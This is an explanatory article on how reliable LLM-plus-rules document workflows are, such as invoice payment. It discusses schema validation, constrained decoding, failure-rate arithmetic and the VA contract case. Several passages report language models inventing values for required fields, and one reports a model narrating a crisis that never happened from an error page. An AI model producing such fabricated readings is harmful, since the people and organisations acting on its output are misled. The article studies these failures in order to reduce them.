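# How reliable are automated workflows in which a language model reads the input and fixed rules act on it?

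## What is the workflow, and what counts as a failure?

Much office work begins with a document that one person wrote for another, such as an invoice, an insurance claim, a doctor's letter or an email asking for a refund. For a long time, software could act on such a document only after a clerk had typed its contents into a form. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to instructions, can now do much of this data entry.

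The resulting workflow has two parts. In the *reading step*, a language model turns the document into a short list of named values, such as a supplier, an amount and a due date. In the *rule-based steps*, ordinary code uses those values to look things up in a database, apply the organisation's rules, and send a payment or an order. This code is *deterministic*, meaning that it always does the same thing with the same values. A language model isn't guaranteed to produce the same values each time it reads the same document, and it can also make mistakes that can't be detected from its output alone.

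### From document to action

Take an invented company that pays its suppliers this way. An invoice arrives as a scan or a PDF. Software passes it to a language model with instructions to fill in a fixed record, and the model returns something like this:

```
{
  "supplier_id": "S-2207",
  "invoice_number": "8841",
  "amount_due": 1475.60,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "due_date": "2026-11-30",
  "bank_account": "DE89370400440532013000"
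}
```

The records are written in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format for names and values that most programming languages can handle. A *schema* specifies which fields a record must contain and what kind of value each may hold. Here the amount must be a number, the currency must come from a list of codes, and the date must have a year, a month and a day. A small program checks each record against the schema and rejects those that do not fit.

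This format validation checks only the surface structure of the data. A schema cannot express certain relations between fields, as JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* explains, so a complicated format needs a second round of validation in ordinary code. In the invoice workflow, the second round uses fixed rules to check whether the supplier is in the company's database, whether the invoice number has come in before, and whether the amount is in the supplier's usual range. A second language model then compares the record with the document. If a record passes every check, the payment code pays the invoice. Otherwise, the record goes into a queue for a clerk.

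A real workflow with nearly the same structure comes from the German central bank, which must decide whether to accept securities as collateral. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) have a language model fill in a JSON record from a prospectus that may run to hundreds of pages. For the simpler criteria, the record holds the value as printed, a normalised version of it and a quotation as evidence. Python code then classes the security as eligible only if it meets all six criteria. The model's role is less cleanly separated from the code's than in the invoice workflow, because the model also makes judgements such as whether the principal amount it has extracted counts as fixed, which is closer to legal interpretation than to reading.

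### Why designers split the work

One reason is repeatability. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign to move C++ projects to a newer build system, with about 6,700 candidate code repositories. The model extracts file names, libraries and settings from the old build file into a JSON record, and templates write the new file. Deterministic code handles whatever must be reproducible or auditable across all repositories, and the model handles only what varies from one repository to the next. The team moved toward this design after an earlier campaign in which a model sorted software packages into classes. The model could put the same package in different classes on different runs, so the engineers replaced it with a lookup in a registry.

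Another reason is that a model can have all the facts right and still apply the rules wrongly. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clinical guidelines, which resemble flow charts that lead from facts such as tumour stage and biomarkers to a treatment. In the paper's system, a model extracts the patient's data and code follows the chart. On one benchmark, the system's agreement with the guideline's conclusion was 96.3%, compared with 83.7% for the best of six arrangements in which the same model followed the chart itself. On a second benchmark, the margin was under half a percentage point. The comparison used small models of about eight billion parameters, and the largest current models may well follow a flow chart better.

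None of this protects against a wrong reading. Suppose that the second page of the invoice above grants a credit of €200, so that the company owes €1,275.60. If the model misses the credit, the record still fits the schema and the payment code has no bugs, but the company pays €1,475.60. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of the field's standard vocabulary, describes the failure of one component as an external fault for the next component that relies on it.

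Lu and colleagues' lung cancer results give some idea of the cost. On the English cases, with the model Qwen3-8B, their system scored 62.5 out of 100 for agreement with reference treatment plans when the researchers supplied the correct tumour stage, and 55.8 when the system had to work out the stage from the patient's record. (Part of that drop could come from the rules that compute the stage, and not from the reading.)

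### What the workflow is supposed to do

The standard for a document workflow is what the sender meant and what the organisation wants done about it. A program can easily test whether a reading passes the schema, but the schema is only an attempt to write down what the workflow needs. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, and point out that a service can comply with its written specification and still fail because the specification described the function badly. The supplier meant to ask for €1,275.60 and the company wants to pay what it owes, so the record with €1,475.60 is a failure even if it passes the schema.

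A *misreading* is an output of the reading step in which at least one wrong field changes what the workflow does. A misspelled street name doesn't count if the payment code never uses it. In the lung cancer experiment, the system got the exact stage right in only 31.9% of the English cases, but the treatment score fell by less than seven points, presumably because different stages often lead to the same treatment.

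A decision can also be right by luck. Hamotskyi and colleagues note that a security is eligible only if its principal amount is fixed, so a model that extracts a different fixed amount from the prospectus still reaches the correct verdict on that criterion. The same mistake could produce a wrong verdict on another prospectus, which is a good reason to score the extracted values as well as the decisions, as they do.

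Some documents have no single right reading. A date written 03/04/2026 may mean 3 April or 4 March. An invoice may list last month's unpaid balance next to the new charges without making clear whether the sender expects one payment or two. Whether a reading of such a document counts as a failure can be "subjective and disputable", in the words of Avižienis and colleagues, and somebody has to judge it.

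The problem also occurs in physics. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, had a model extract limits on dark matter from research papers, and ran the same configuration twice. Measured accuracy shifted by at least a tenth of a power of ten, roughly 26%, for seven of the 92 papers they could compare in both runs. The two largest shifts came from different choices of physical scenario and rescaling, not from careless curve tracing. The reference data are also uncertain, because curators had often read the values off printed figures. An organisation that wants to measure a failure rate therefore has to decide beforehand who determines the correct reading of ambiguous documents, and whether the correct response to some of them is to ask the sender. Otherwise, two auditors with different conventions could report different rates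 for the same month.

### Loud and silent failures

A *loud failure* stops the workflow or raises an alarm. A *silent failure* passes every check, and the workflow carries out the wrong action. (Avižienis and colleagues speak of signalled and unsignalled failures, and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, which is nearly the reverse.)

The difference is mostly in how much damage each failure does. A clerk can fix a record with a missing amount in a few minutes. An overpayment can go unnoticed until an audit, since the supplier who received it has little reason to report it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes silent failures in data analysis as ones that "look like normal completions". For example, a database query runs without an error message but groups the figures by the wrong key or omits an exclusion the user asked for.

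The number of silent failures depends partly on whether anyone can test the result before relying on it. In the C++ campaign at Bloomberg, the software compiled each migrated project and ran its tests before any developer saw the change. In a parallel campaign for Python packages, Corchero and colleagues had weaker checks, and a package with a wrong dependency could build and pass them all, then break when the owning team ran the application. An invoice payment is more like the Python case, because no one can test a payment before making it.

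Designers can also make a loud failure silent without intending to. In the clinical-trial system of *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (2026), code checks that each value from the model has the expected type. If a value fails, the system uses simple text matching or a default value so that work can continue. But if an invoice workflow filled in "EUR" whenever the currency was missing, a Swiss supplier's invoice would be paid incorrectly instead of going into the queue. The invented company uses no such defaults.

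Evidence on how silent failures are discovered in practice is limited. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system built on language models. People looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while most of the automated checks kept passing. In one incident, an error page ended up in the stored data, and the model turned it into an industry analysis of a crisis that had never happened. Wu operates the system and included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the study cannot show how common silent failures are relative to loud ones, and the 70% may not apply to other systems.

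### Misreadings and defects in the rules

A payment can also be wrong when the record is correct. If the code takes an early-payment discount one day after the discount has expired, every invoice that meets the condition is paid incorrectly until a programmer fixes the rule, and that one fix works for all of them. Corchero and colleagues make this distinction for their build files. A wrong file comes either from an extraction error, which calls for a tighter schema or better instructions to the model, or from a bug in a template, which they fix once for every repository. Misreadings are harder to fix, because better instructions may reduce their number without eliminating them.

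Saving the model's output before the rules act on it makes it possible to tell which part failed. Zabolotnii (2026), in *LLM StructCore*, calls this a debugging boundary. In his system, a model summarises a doctor's notes, and code uses the summary to fill in a clinical form with 134 items. The code cannot recover a fact missing from the summary, and he attributes more than 85% of errors to such omissions. That share is hard to reconcile with his results on 80 English notes, which count 170 unsupported entries and 128 missed ones. At most, it could apply to the missed entries. The rules also added unsupported entries, including 13 on the Italian notes from a rule that inferred cardiovascular disease from the patient's treatment.

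### The invoice workflow in numbers

The invented company has the following rates. They are round figures for working through the arithmetic and do not describe any real model.

| Event | Rate | Number per month |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices received | | 100,000 |
| Record fails the schema and goes to the queue | 0.5% of invoices | 500 |
| Record passes the schema but contains a misreading that affects payment | 2% of invoices | 2,000 |
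| Fixed-rule checks miss the misreading | 20% of misreadings | 400 |
| Second model, tested on all misreadings, misses the misreading | 10% of misreadings | 200 |
| Defects in the rules cause a wrong payment | | 5 |

The 500 schema failures are loud. The 5 payments from defective rules are silent, and so is every misreading that gets past both checks.

Reliability engineers, who estimate how often technical systems fail, ask what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* bases its account of risk on these questions, and the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* traces them to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. The invoice company would ask how a wrong payment can be sent, how many are sent in each of these ways in a month, and how much money they involve.

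Answering "how often" takes a little probability. Suppose a commuter's train runs late on 20 of 200 working days. The *probability* of a late train is 20/200, or 0.1. Her connecting bus is also late on 20 of the 200 days, so its probability of being late is 0.1 as well. The *conditional probability* of a late bus, given a late train, looks only at the 20 days with a late train. If the bus was late on 12 of those, it is 12/20, or 0.6. The two delays would be *independent* if a late train left the probability of a late bus unchanged at 0.1. In general,

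P(both late) = P(train late) × P(bus late, given train late).

If train and bus delays were independent, the probability of both would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 2 days in 200. For the commuter it was actually 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 12 days, because snow delays both trains and buses.

The second model checking the invoices misses 10% of all misreadings, but the number that reach payment depends on its *conditional miss rate*, the share it misses among the 400 misreadings that the fixed rules let through. If those 400 are difficult for any reader, the share could be well above 10%.

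## How can a reading be valid in form and wrong in content?

The invented company's reading step produces 2,500 faulty records a month, and the schema stops only 500 of them. The other 2,000 have the right fields and types of value, but each has at least one wrong value. Software can reduce the 500 towards zero by preventing the model from writing malformed records, but this does not reduce the 2,000 and may add to them.

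### Forcing the form

A language model writes its output in small pieces called *tokens*, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. *Constrained decoding* changes what the software can pick from:

1. A program compares the text so far with the schema and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record.
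2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, and the software picks from those.

After `"amount_due":`, the schema allows only the start of a number, so the model cannot write "see page 2". If every step must follow the schema, the finished record will fit it.

The invoice affects the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, but not which tokens the schema allows. The schema allows both 1475.60 and 1275.60 because both are numbers, whichever one is on the invoice. Excluding tokens can even make the answer worse. Suppose that an invoice has no due date, and that where the date should begin, the model gives a probability of 0.90 to `null` (JSON's marker for "no value"), 0.06 to the quotation mark that opens a date, and 0.04 to everything else. If the schema requires a date, only the quotation mark is allowed,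 and its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.06/0.06 = 1. After that, the schema allows only digits and hyphens in the pattern of a date, so the company gets a correctly formatted due date that isn't on the invoice.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, reports that enforcing a schema during decoding raised the share of valid outputs but shifted errors into valid outputs with wrong answers. Asking the model to try again helps with broken JSON, but a wrong answer in valid JSON doesn't trigger a second attempt.

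### Fields with nothing to put in them

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much a required field pushes models to invent content. It gave thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in a form that required a value in every field. Any concrete description of the reaction was an invention, since the models had no replies to read.

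| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with a "no evidence" option | Invented with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It almost always said in prose that there was no reply data, and it chose the "no evidence" option every time the form offered one. When the form had no such option, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. The option helped much less with the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

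Haiku's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because in all 40 trials with required fields the model returned prose explaining why it couldn't fill in the form. In the invoice workflow that failure would be obvious, and a clerk would deal with it. Constrained decoding rules out a prose refusal, so the same failure could go unnoticed. Usman tried constrained decoding on five open-weight models, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values. In about 200 trials, none of them used that option in any of the three fields that described the reaction. A written instruction not to infer sentiment also made no difference to four of the six models he tested with required fields.

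The type of field also affects whether a model invents content. In a second test, with support tickets from calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available. An invoice's currency code and due date are more like the mood field, since neither allows such a note.

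Usman built his inputs to have no answer, so his rates describe what a model does when the answer is missing. They don't measure how many of an organisation's own documents lack one. Results from one kind of document may not carry over to another, either. Sonnet invented a crowd's opinion in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. Even so, the remedy is easy enough to try. The company can permit `null` in the due-date field, test whether its own model uses it, and then have the rules send every record with a `null` due date to the queue.

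Some designs require the model to supply a value even when it cannot find one. A prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract structured data from images, instructs the model to fill a required field with the schema's default if it cannot find the value. If there is no default and the field has a fixed list, the model should use the first permitted value. With no default and a list of currency codes that began with AUD, an invoice without a currency would be recorded in Australian dollars. If the workflow then made a payment, this would be as risky as a default currency in the code.

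A schema that requires a minimum number of entries can have a similar effect. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open-weight models padded their lists when the schema required more items than the document contained. Most of the added entries were real text from the document, such as a sign-off at the end of an email. If a schema requires three line items and an invoice has only one, the model could list the subtotal and a delivery note as the other two. Both would pass a check that each entry appears on the page.

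### Kinds of misreading

A well-formed record can contain errors other than invented values. The table gives an invoice example of each kind of error, and every record in it would pass the schema.

| Kind | The invoice | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | €1,475.60 on page 1, less a €200 credit on page 2 | An amount of 1475.60 |
| Right value in the wrong field | Invoice date 31 October, due date 30 November | A due date of 2026-10-31 |
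| Omission | A 2% discount for payment within ten days | An empty optional discount field |
| Invention | No due date | A due date of 2026-11-30 |
| Wrong unit or date convention | 11/12/2026 from a US supplier, meaning 12 November | A due date of 2026-12-11 |
| Unresolved ambiguity | One bank account in the letterhead, another in the footer | One of the two accounts |
| Damage before the model reads | A total of €1,275.60, which the scanning software turns into 1,215.60 | An amount of 1215.60 |

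Tests that compare a record with a reference can distinguish several of these errors. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts an omission when the reference has a value that the output lacks, and a hallucination (an invented value) when the reference is `null` but the output has a value. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) measures the share of values that appear anywhere in the output and the share that appear in the correct place. The difference is the share of misplaced values. The invoice date in the due-date field is one of these, and searching the invoice for "31 October" wouldn't expose it.

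When an invoice could refer to either of two bank accounts, the record has room for only one. The other is left out, so nothing in the record would make later code stop.

Omissions are difficult for a different reason: they leave the rules nothing to work on. Zabolotnii attributes most of the errors in StructCore, his system for filling in clinical forms, to omissions. The model's summaries of the doctor's notes were all correctly formatted and parsed as JSON, but the completed forms scored only about 0.65 out of 1 on the English development notes. Two different large models left the same number of entries missing on those notes. Some of the omitted facts are rare, such as a foreign body in the airway, and others are only implied in the notes. Zabolotnii instructed the model to include only what is explicitly stated in the notes, which probably prevents some inventions but causes more omissions.

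Damage to a text before the model reads it is easy to overlook, because the model may have copied the damaged text perfectly. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract topics and supporting quotations from 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation. They attribute the most significant and least recoverable errors to two earlier steps: optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into characters, and the splitting of documents into passages. OCR sometimes garbled tables or read across two columns instead of down each one.

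The splitting step then scored each passage from a PDF by its length and its share of letters, with a penalty for digits, and withheld low-scoring passages from the model. This worked well on ordinary prose and badly on tables. On an invoice, it would probably discard the lines with the amounts. Bertaglia and colleagues also found that 99.1% of the model's quotations matched the source passages. Most of the responses were web-form texts, which skipped both OCR and splitting. But the passages from the 259 PDF attachments had been through both steps, so a match there shows that the model copied the passage accurately but doesn't show that the passage agrees with the original page.

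### How often well-formed values are wrong

The widest comparison is *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), which gave 21 models (20 for the transcripts) a text, a question and a schema. It counted each value in the answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. The models received every source as text, including the documents and meetings, so the scores don't include errors they might make in processing images or audio.

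| Source | Records | Best share of values exactly right | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 |
| Text from images of documents | 209 | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Across the sources, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema for 99.3% of records, but the model got every value right in 46.9%. Both figures give more weight to records with complicated schemas, and the second excludes the transcripts. A single wrong value makes the whole record count as wrong, so scores for whole records are much lower than scores for individual values. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of values right but only 48.6% of whole records.

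The scoring is harsh. "United States" is marked wrong where the reference has "American", as is "First of December" for "December 1st", and a correct list in a different order loses points. This lowers scores most on the transcripts, where a typical question asks for the decisions and tasks from a meeting, and two good answers will rarely use the same words. Amounts and account numbers leave less room for rewording. With partial credit for shared words, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the transcripts rises from 23.7% to 46.4%.

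There are other reasons for caution. Singh and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, so the models might do better in normal use. They estimate that about 3% of the reference records for the Wikipedia passages still contain errors. Their listed addresses are at Interfaze, and a model called Interfaze-Beta is sixth in their overall table, so an independent repeat would be useful.

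The scores therefore probably understate what the models can do, but the gap between form and content is harder to explain away. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 passed the schema on 99.9% of records and scored only 88.7% even with partial credit. Some of the mismatches are plain errors, as when a model changed a target market of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35".

Singh and colleagues also used the transcripts to test how enforcing the schema affected three models' output. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of records that matched the schema rose by almost ten points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. None of the three models reached 100%, so a provider's "enforced" schema may guarantee less than constrained decoding does in principle. Singh and colleagues don't explain the remaining failures,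 but one possible cause is an answer reaching their length limit before its closing bracket.

Results for newer models are mostly about form. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment, a program could parse the JSON in all 872 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and in 98.4% of those from Claude Opus 5. The same test shows that an answer can also be invalid in form but correct in content. Only 34.2% of MiniMax-M3's answers parsed, but a looser search found a verdict in every answer, and 70.1% of those verdicts agreed with the reference.

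Recent work gives no sign that content errors have gone away, although it covers few of the latest models. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash extract fields from documents and counted a value as right if it matched the reference, ignoring capitals and spaces. The model was right on 60.0% of fields in a mixed set of business documents, and on 77.2% and 86.4% in two sets of official forms. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) reports that automatic scoring flagged discrepancies in outputs that had passed the schema, especially in extraction, but human reviewers had not yet confirmed that these were real errors.

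These figures don't measure how often a model misreads invoices. A mismatch with a reference counts as a misreading only if it changes what the workflow does, and a company's invoices may be much easier or harder to read than a benchmark's records.

### When the evidence gets worse

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) gives one reason not to count on a falling pass rate to warn an organisation that its inputs have deteriorated. Rahman prepared 60 cases from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, each in four versions: intact, condensed with some detail lost, with parts missing, and with conflicting material added. For every version, one model, GLM-5.2, made a decision, audited it, and then tried to repair any problem in an escalation stage.

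Rahman recorded how often software could parse the output (parser validity) and how often the stage succeeded. The table shows the change in each from the intact version, in percentage points, with parser validity first.

| Stage | Condensed | Parts missing | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | +33.9 / −50.8 | +6.8 / −50.8 | +29.8 / −49.1 |
| Audit | +27.6 / −51.7 | +15.5 / −51.7 | +36.8 / −50.9 |
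| Escalation | +30.0 / −41.7 | +11.7 / −41.7 | +22.0 / −40.7 |

In all nine comparisons, success fell while estimated parser validity rose. The three rises for missing parts could be chance, since their 95% intervals include zero. Validity also had a lot of room to rise, because only 42% to 52% of outputs parsed when the evidence was intact. These results come from a single run of one model, and a pipeline with validity near 100% at the start might behave differently.

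The fall in success is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 misread the damaged cases. A stage succeeded only if its output parsed and the model itself gave a positive judgement of validity, and no independent person checked the results. The success rate was zero in every condition with damaged evidence, yet all 141 audit outputs that parsed in those conditions also reported the damage. A model could apparently fail by correctly reporting that its evidence was inadequate. The experiment does show that an organisation tracking only the share of outputs that parse could have seen an improvement while its evidence was getting worse.

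### Misread contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and reported on them in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The script gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and had it extract the contract number, total value and other details. In a second pass, the model used the same excerpt to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could do without.

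The first pass valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. A schema would have accepted the figure because it is a valid number. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that such errors occurred when the model received an outdated version of the contract or picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in public databases, so the model didn't need to extract them from the contracts.

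Extraction and the "munchable" judgement were automatic. A model, rather than fixed rules, made the judgement, which makes the script riskier in that respect than the invoice workflow. By official account, people handled the later steps. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the flagged contracts at the top. He told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The VA's press secretary also described multiple reviews by employees.

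It is unclear how thorough those reviews were. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had cancelled. ProPublica did not show that a misread value caused any of those cancellations, and nearly all the model's justifications were based on "direct patient care". The case does document many silent misreadings that reached the people making the decisions.

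One contract also shows the limits of a "not stated" option. The model labelled every field "not found", which may have been accurate for the text it could see. The second pass flagged the contract anyway, treating it as one for administrative support. The contract actually covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. Allowing `null` in the invoice record would not help either if the payment code carried on without the missing value.

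## What does a language model's failure rate mean?

In the invented company, 2% of invoices lead to a well-formed record with a misreading. Two different kinds of model could have that rate. One might misread the same 2,000 invoices in every 100,000 however often it ran, and always read the others correctly. Another might have a 2% chance of misreading any invoice each time it reads one, so it would usually correct a mistake on a second attempt. Reading every invoice again would be very effective, but only with the second model.

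### Random failures and systematic faults

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control and protection systems whose failure could hurt people. Its central standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, classifies failures by cause. A *random hardware failure* occurs at an unpredictable time because a physical part has degraded, as when a relay wears out. Engineers can run a thousand relays, count the failures and calculate a rate. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Failures and Failure Classification* that this rate can be constant during a part's useful life but not while the part is new or wearing out.

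A *systematic failure* is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", according to the standard's definition in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014). Only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can eliminate it. The invoice code that takes an early-payment discount one day too late has this kind of fault.

*Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes a note in the standard. According to the note, nobody can accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. A language model has no parts that wear out, so its failures would seem to be systematic, yet people routinely quote error rates for it.

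### A failure rate for ordinary software

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the distinction very misleading. The word "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure. A program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until a programmer removes the fault. But people who rely on the program want to know how often it fails, and that depends on how often inputs that trigger the fault arrive. Nobody knows when they will arrive, so Littlewood argued that software needs the same probabilistic measures as hardware.

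*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the model behind this argument in more detail. The model starts from the set of all demands that a system could receive. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, one demand is a sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates. The *operational profile*, which the paper calls the demand profile, gives the probability of each demand coming next. A program's *probability of failure on demand* is the sum of the probabilities of the demands on which it fails. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, although the regulator later accepted one failure in 1,000.

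The invoice code works the same way. If 5 of every 100,000 invoices trigger the discount fault, the fault adds 0.00005 to the code's probability of failure. Fixing the fault lowers that probability by the same amount, as long as the fix doesn't introduce another fault.

This answers the standard's objection only in part. A failure rate can be stated even when future inputs are uncertain, but it holds for one operational profile, and measuring it requires test inputs that resemble those in use. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) describes this as one of the main problems with reliability testing and recalculates a bound on the failure rate from changes in how often each segment of the program runs. His method would be hard to apply to a language model, because the model does much the same arithmetic for every document.

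### Adding the variation between runs

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply the software formula to a neural network that always gives the same label to the same input. Each input counts as 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. They multiply this by the input's probability in use and add up the results, which gives the network's probability of failure on demand. For a model whose output can vary, the 1 or 0 becomes a probability:

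overall failure rate = Σ π(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

Here π(x) is how often the input x occurs in use, and p(x) is the chance that the model misreads x on one run. Some invoices are harder than others, so p(x) differs between inputs. If p(x) is neither 0 nor 1, the result for a single invoice can also differ between runs.

Suppose that the model misreads 1% of invoices on every run, perhaps because it always overlooks a credit on the second page. It misreads each of the other 99% on 1% of runs. Then the rate is

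0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, or 1.99%.

That is almost exactly the company's 2%. About 1,000 of the month's misreadings come from invoices the model always gets wrong, and 990 from invoices it nearly always gets right.

The failure rate can change when the mix of invoices changes, even if the model stays the same. If the company takes over a business with many second-page credits, and the share of invoices that the model always misreads rises from 1% to 2%, the rate becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98%. The company can prepare for this by measuring a separate rate for each type of invoice and weighting it by that type's share of the post. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) build their estimates this way in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, with weights for each domain and subdomain in which people use a model.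 They criticise benchmark scores for ignoring the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also define reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. For 100 invoices at a failure rate of 1.99%, this is 0.9801¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the same profile, so they restrict it to tasks that each begin in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. Forty invoices in one morning from a supplier with a new layout would also violate the assumption.

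The company can easily estimate the overall rate without listing every possible invoice. It can draw invoices at random from those that arrive, run each one once with its production settings, and have someone check the readings. The share of misreadings estimates the whole sum, even though π(x) and p(x) remain unknown for every invoice.

One run per invoice can't show how much of the rate comes from errors that repeat. Two runs can. The probability that both are wrong is

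Σ π(x) · p(x)² = 0.01 × 1² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0101.

So if the first run misreads an invoice, the chance that the second does too is 0.0101/0.0199, or about 51%. If the runs were independent, it would be 1.99%. A difficult invoice makes both runs more likely to fail, just as snow affected both the commuter's train and bus.

### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

Many developers try to remove variation between runs with a setting called *temperature*. Above zero, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At zero, it always takes the most probable token. In theory, the output is then the same every time, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). In practice, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it can still differ, even when the developer also fixes the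 random seed.

The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but they have the same problem on a smaller scale.

A provider's server handles requests from several customers together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the size of the batch affects the way the processor splits up its additions, and hence their order. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the result, usually with no visible effect. But if a digit in the amount is smudged and the model gives 4 and 2 almost equal probabilities, a change in the last decimal place can decide which is more probable. *How Much Determinism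 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes this mechanism. The model continues from whichever digit the software picked, so later tokens may change too.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, attributes most of the variation in a model's results for the same request to batching. The same batch can give the same result each time, but a customer can't control which other requests share it. The remedy is serving software whose result for one request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Littlewood noted in 2000 that some failures in ordinary software are also difficult to reproduce, because they depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.

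Identical outputs let an engineer reproduce an error and investigate it, but they are not evidence that the reading is correct. If the model gives the wrong digit a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45, random draws produce the wrong digit on 55% of runs, and a temperature of zero produces it on practically all of them. A temperature of zero would probably remove many of the occasional errors on invoices that the model reads correctly on 99% of runs, but it would not help with invoices that the model always misreads.

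### Voting among several runs

Another common remedy is to read each invoice three times and accept the value that at least two runs agree on. Suppose each run misreads a particular invoice with probability p, and wrong runs all give the same wrong value. If the runs on that invoice are independent, the vote is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| Misreading on one run | Misreading after a vote of three |
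|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 100% | 100% |

Voting reduces errors on invoices that the model usually reads correctly and increases them on invoices that it usually misreads. For the company's mix of invoices, the error rate after voting is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0003, or about 1.03%, which is about 1,030 misreadings a month. An engineer who put the overall rate of 1.99% into the voting formula, as though every invoice were equally hard, would expect a rate of 0.12%, or about 120 misreadings a month.

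How well repeated runs catch errors depends largely on whether the wrong runs agree. If three runs turn a blurred total into three different amounts, there is no majority, and the workflow can send the invoice to a clerk. The company could also stop at two runs and queue every invoice on which they differ. In the example, about 1,010 misreadings would then get through and about 1,960 invoices would go to the queue. A third run mainly saves the clerks work and does almost nothing about errors that repeat.

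### Errors that repeat

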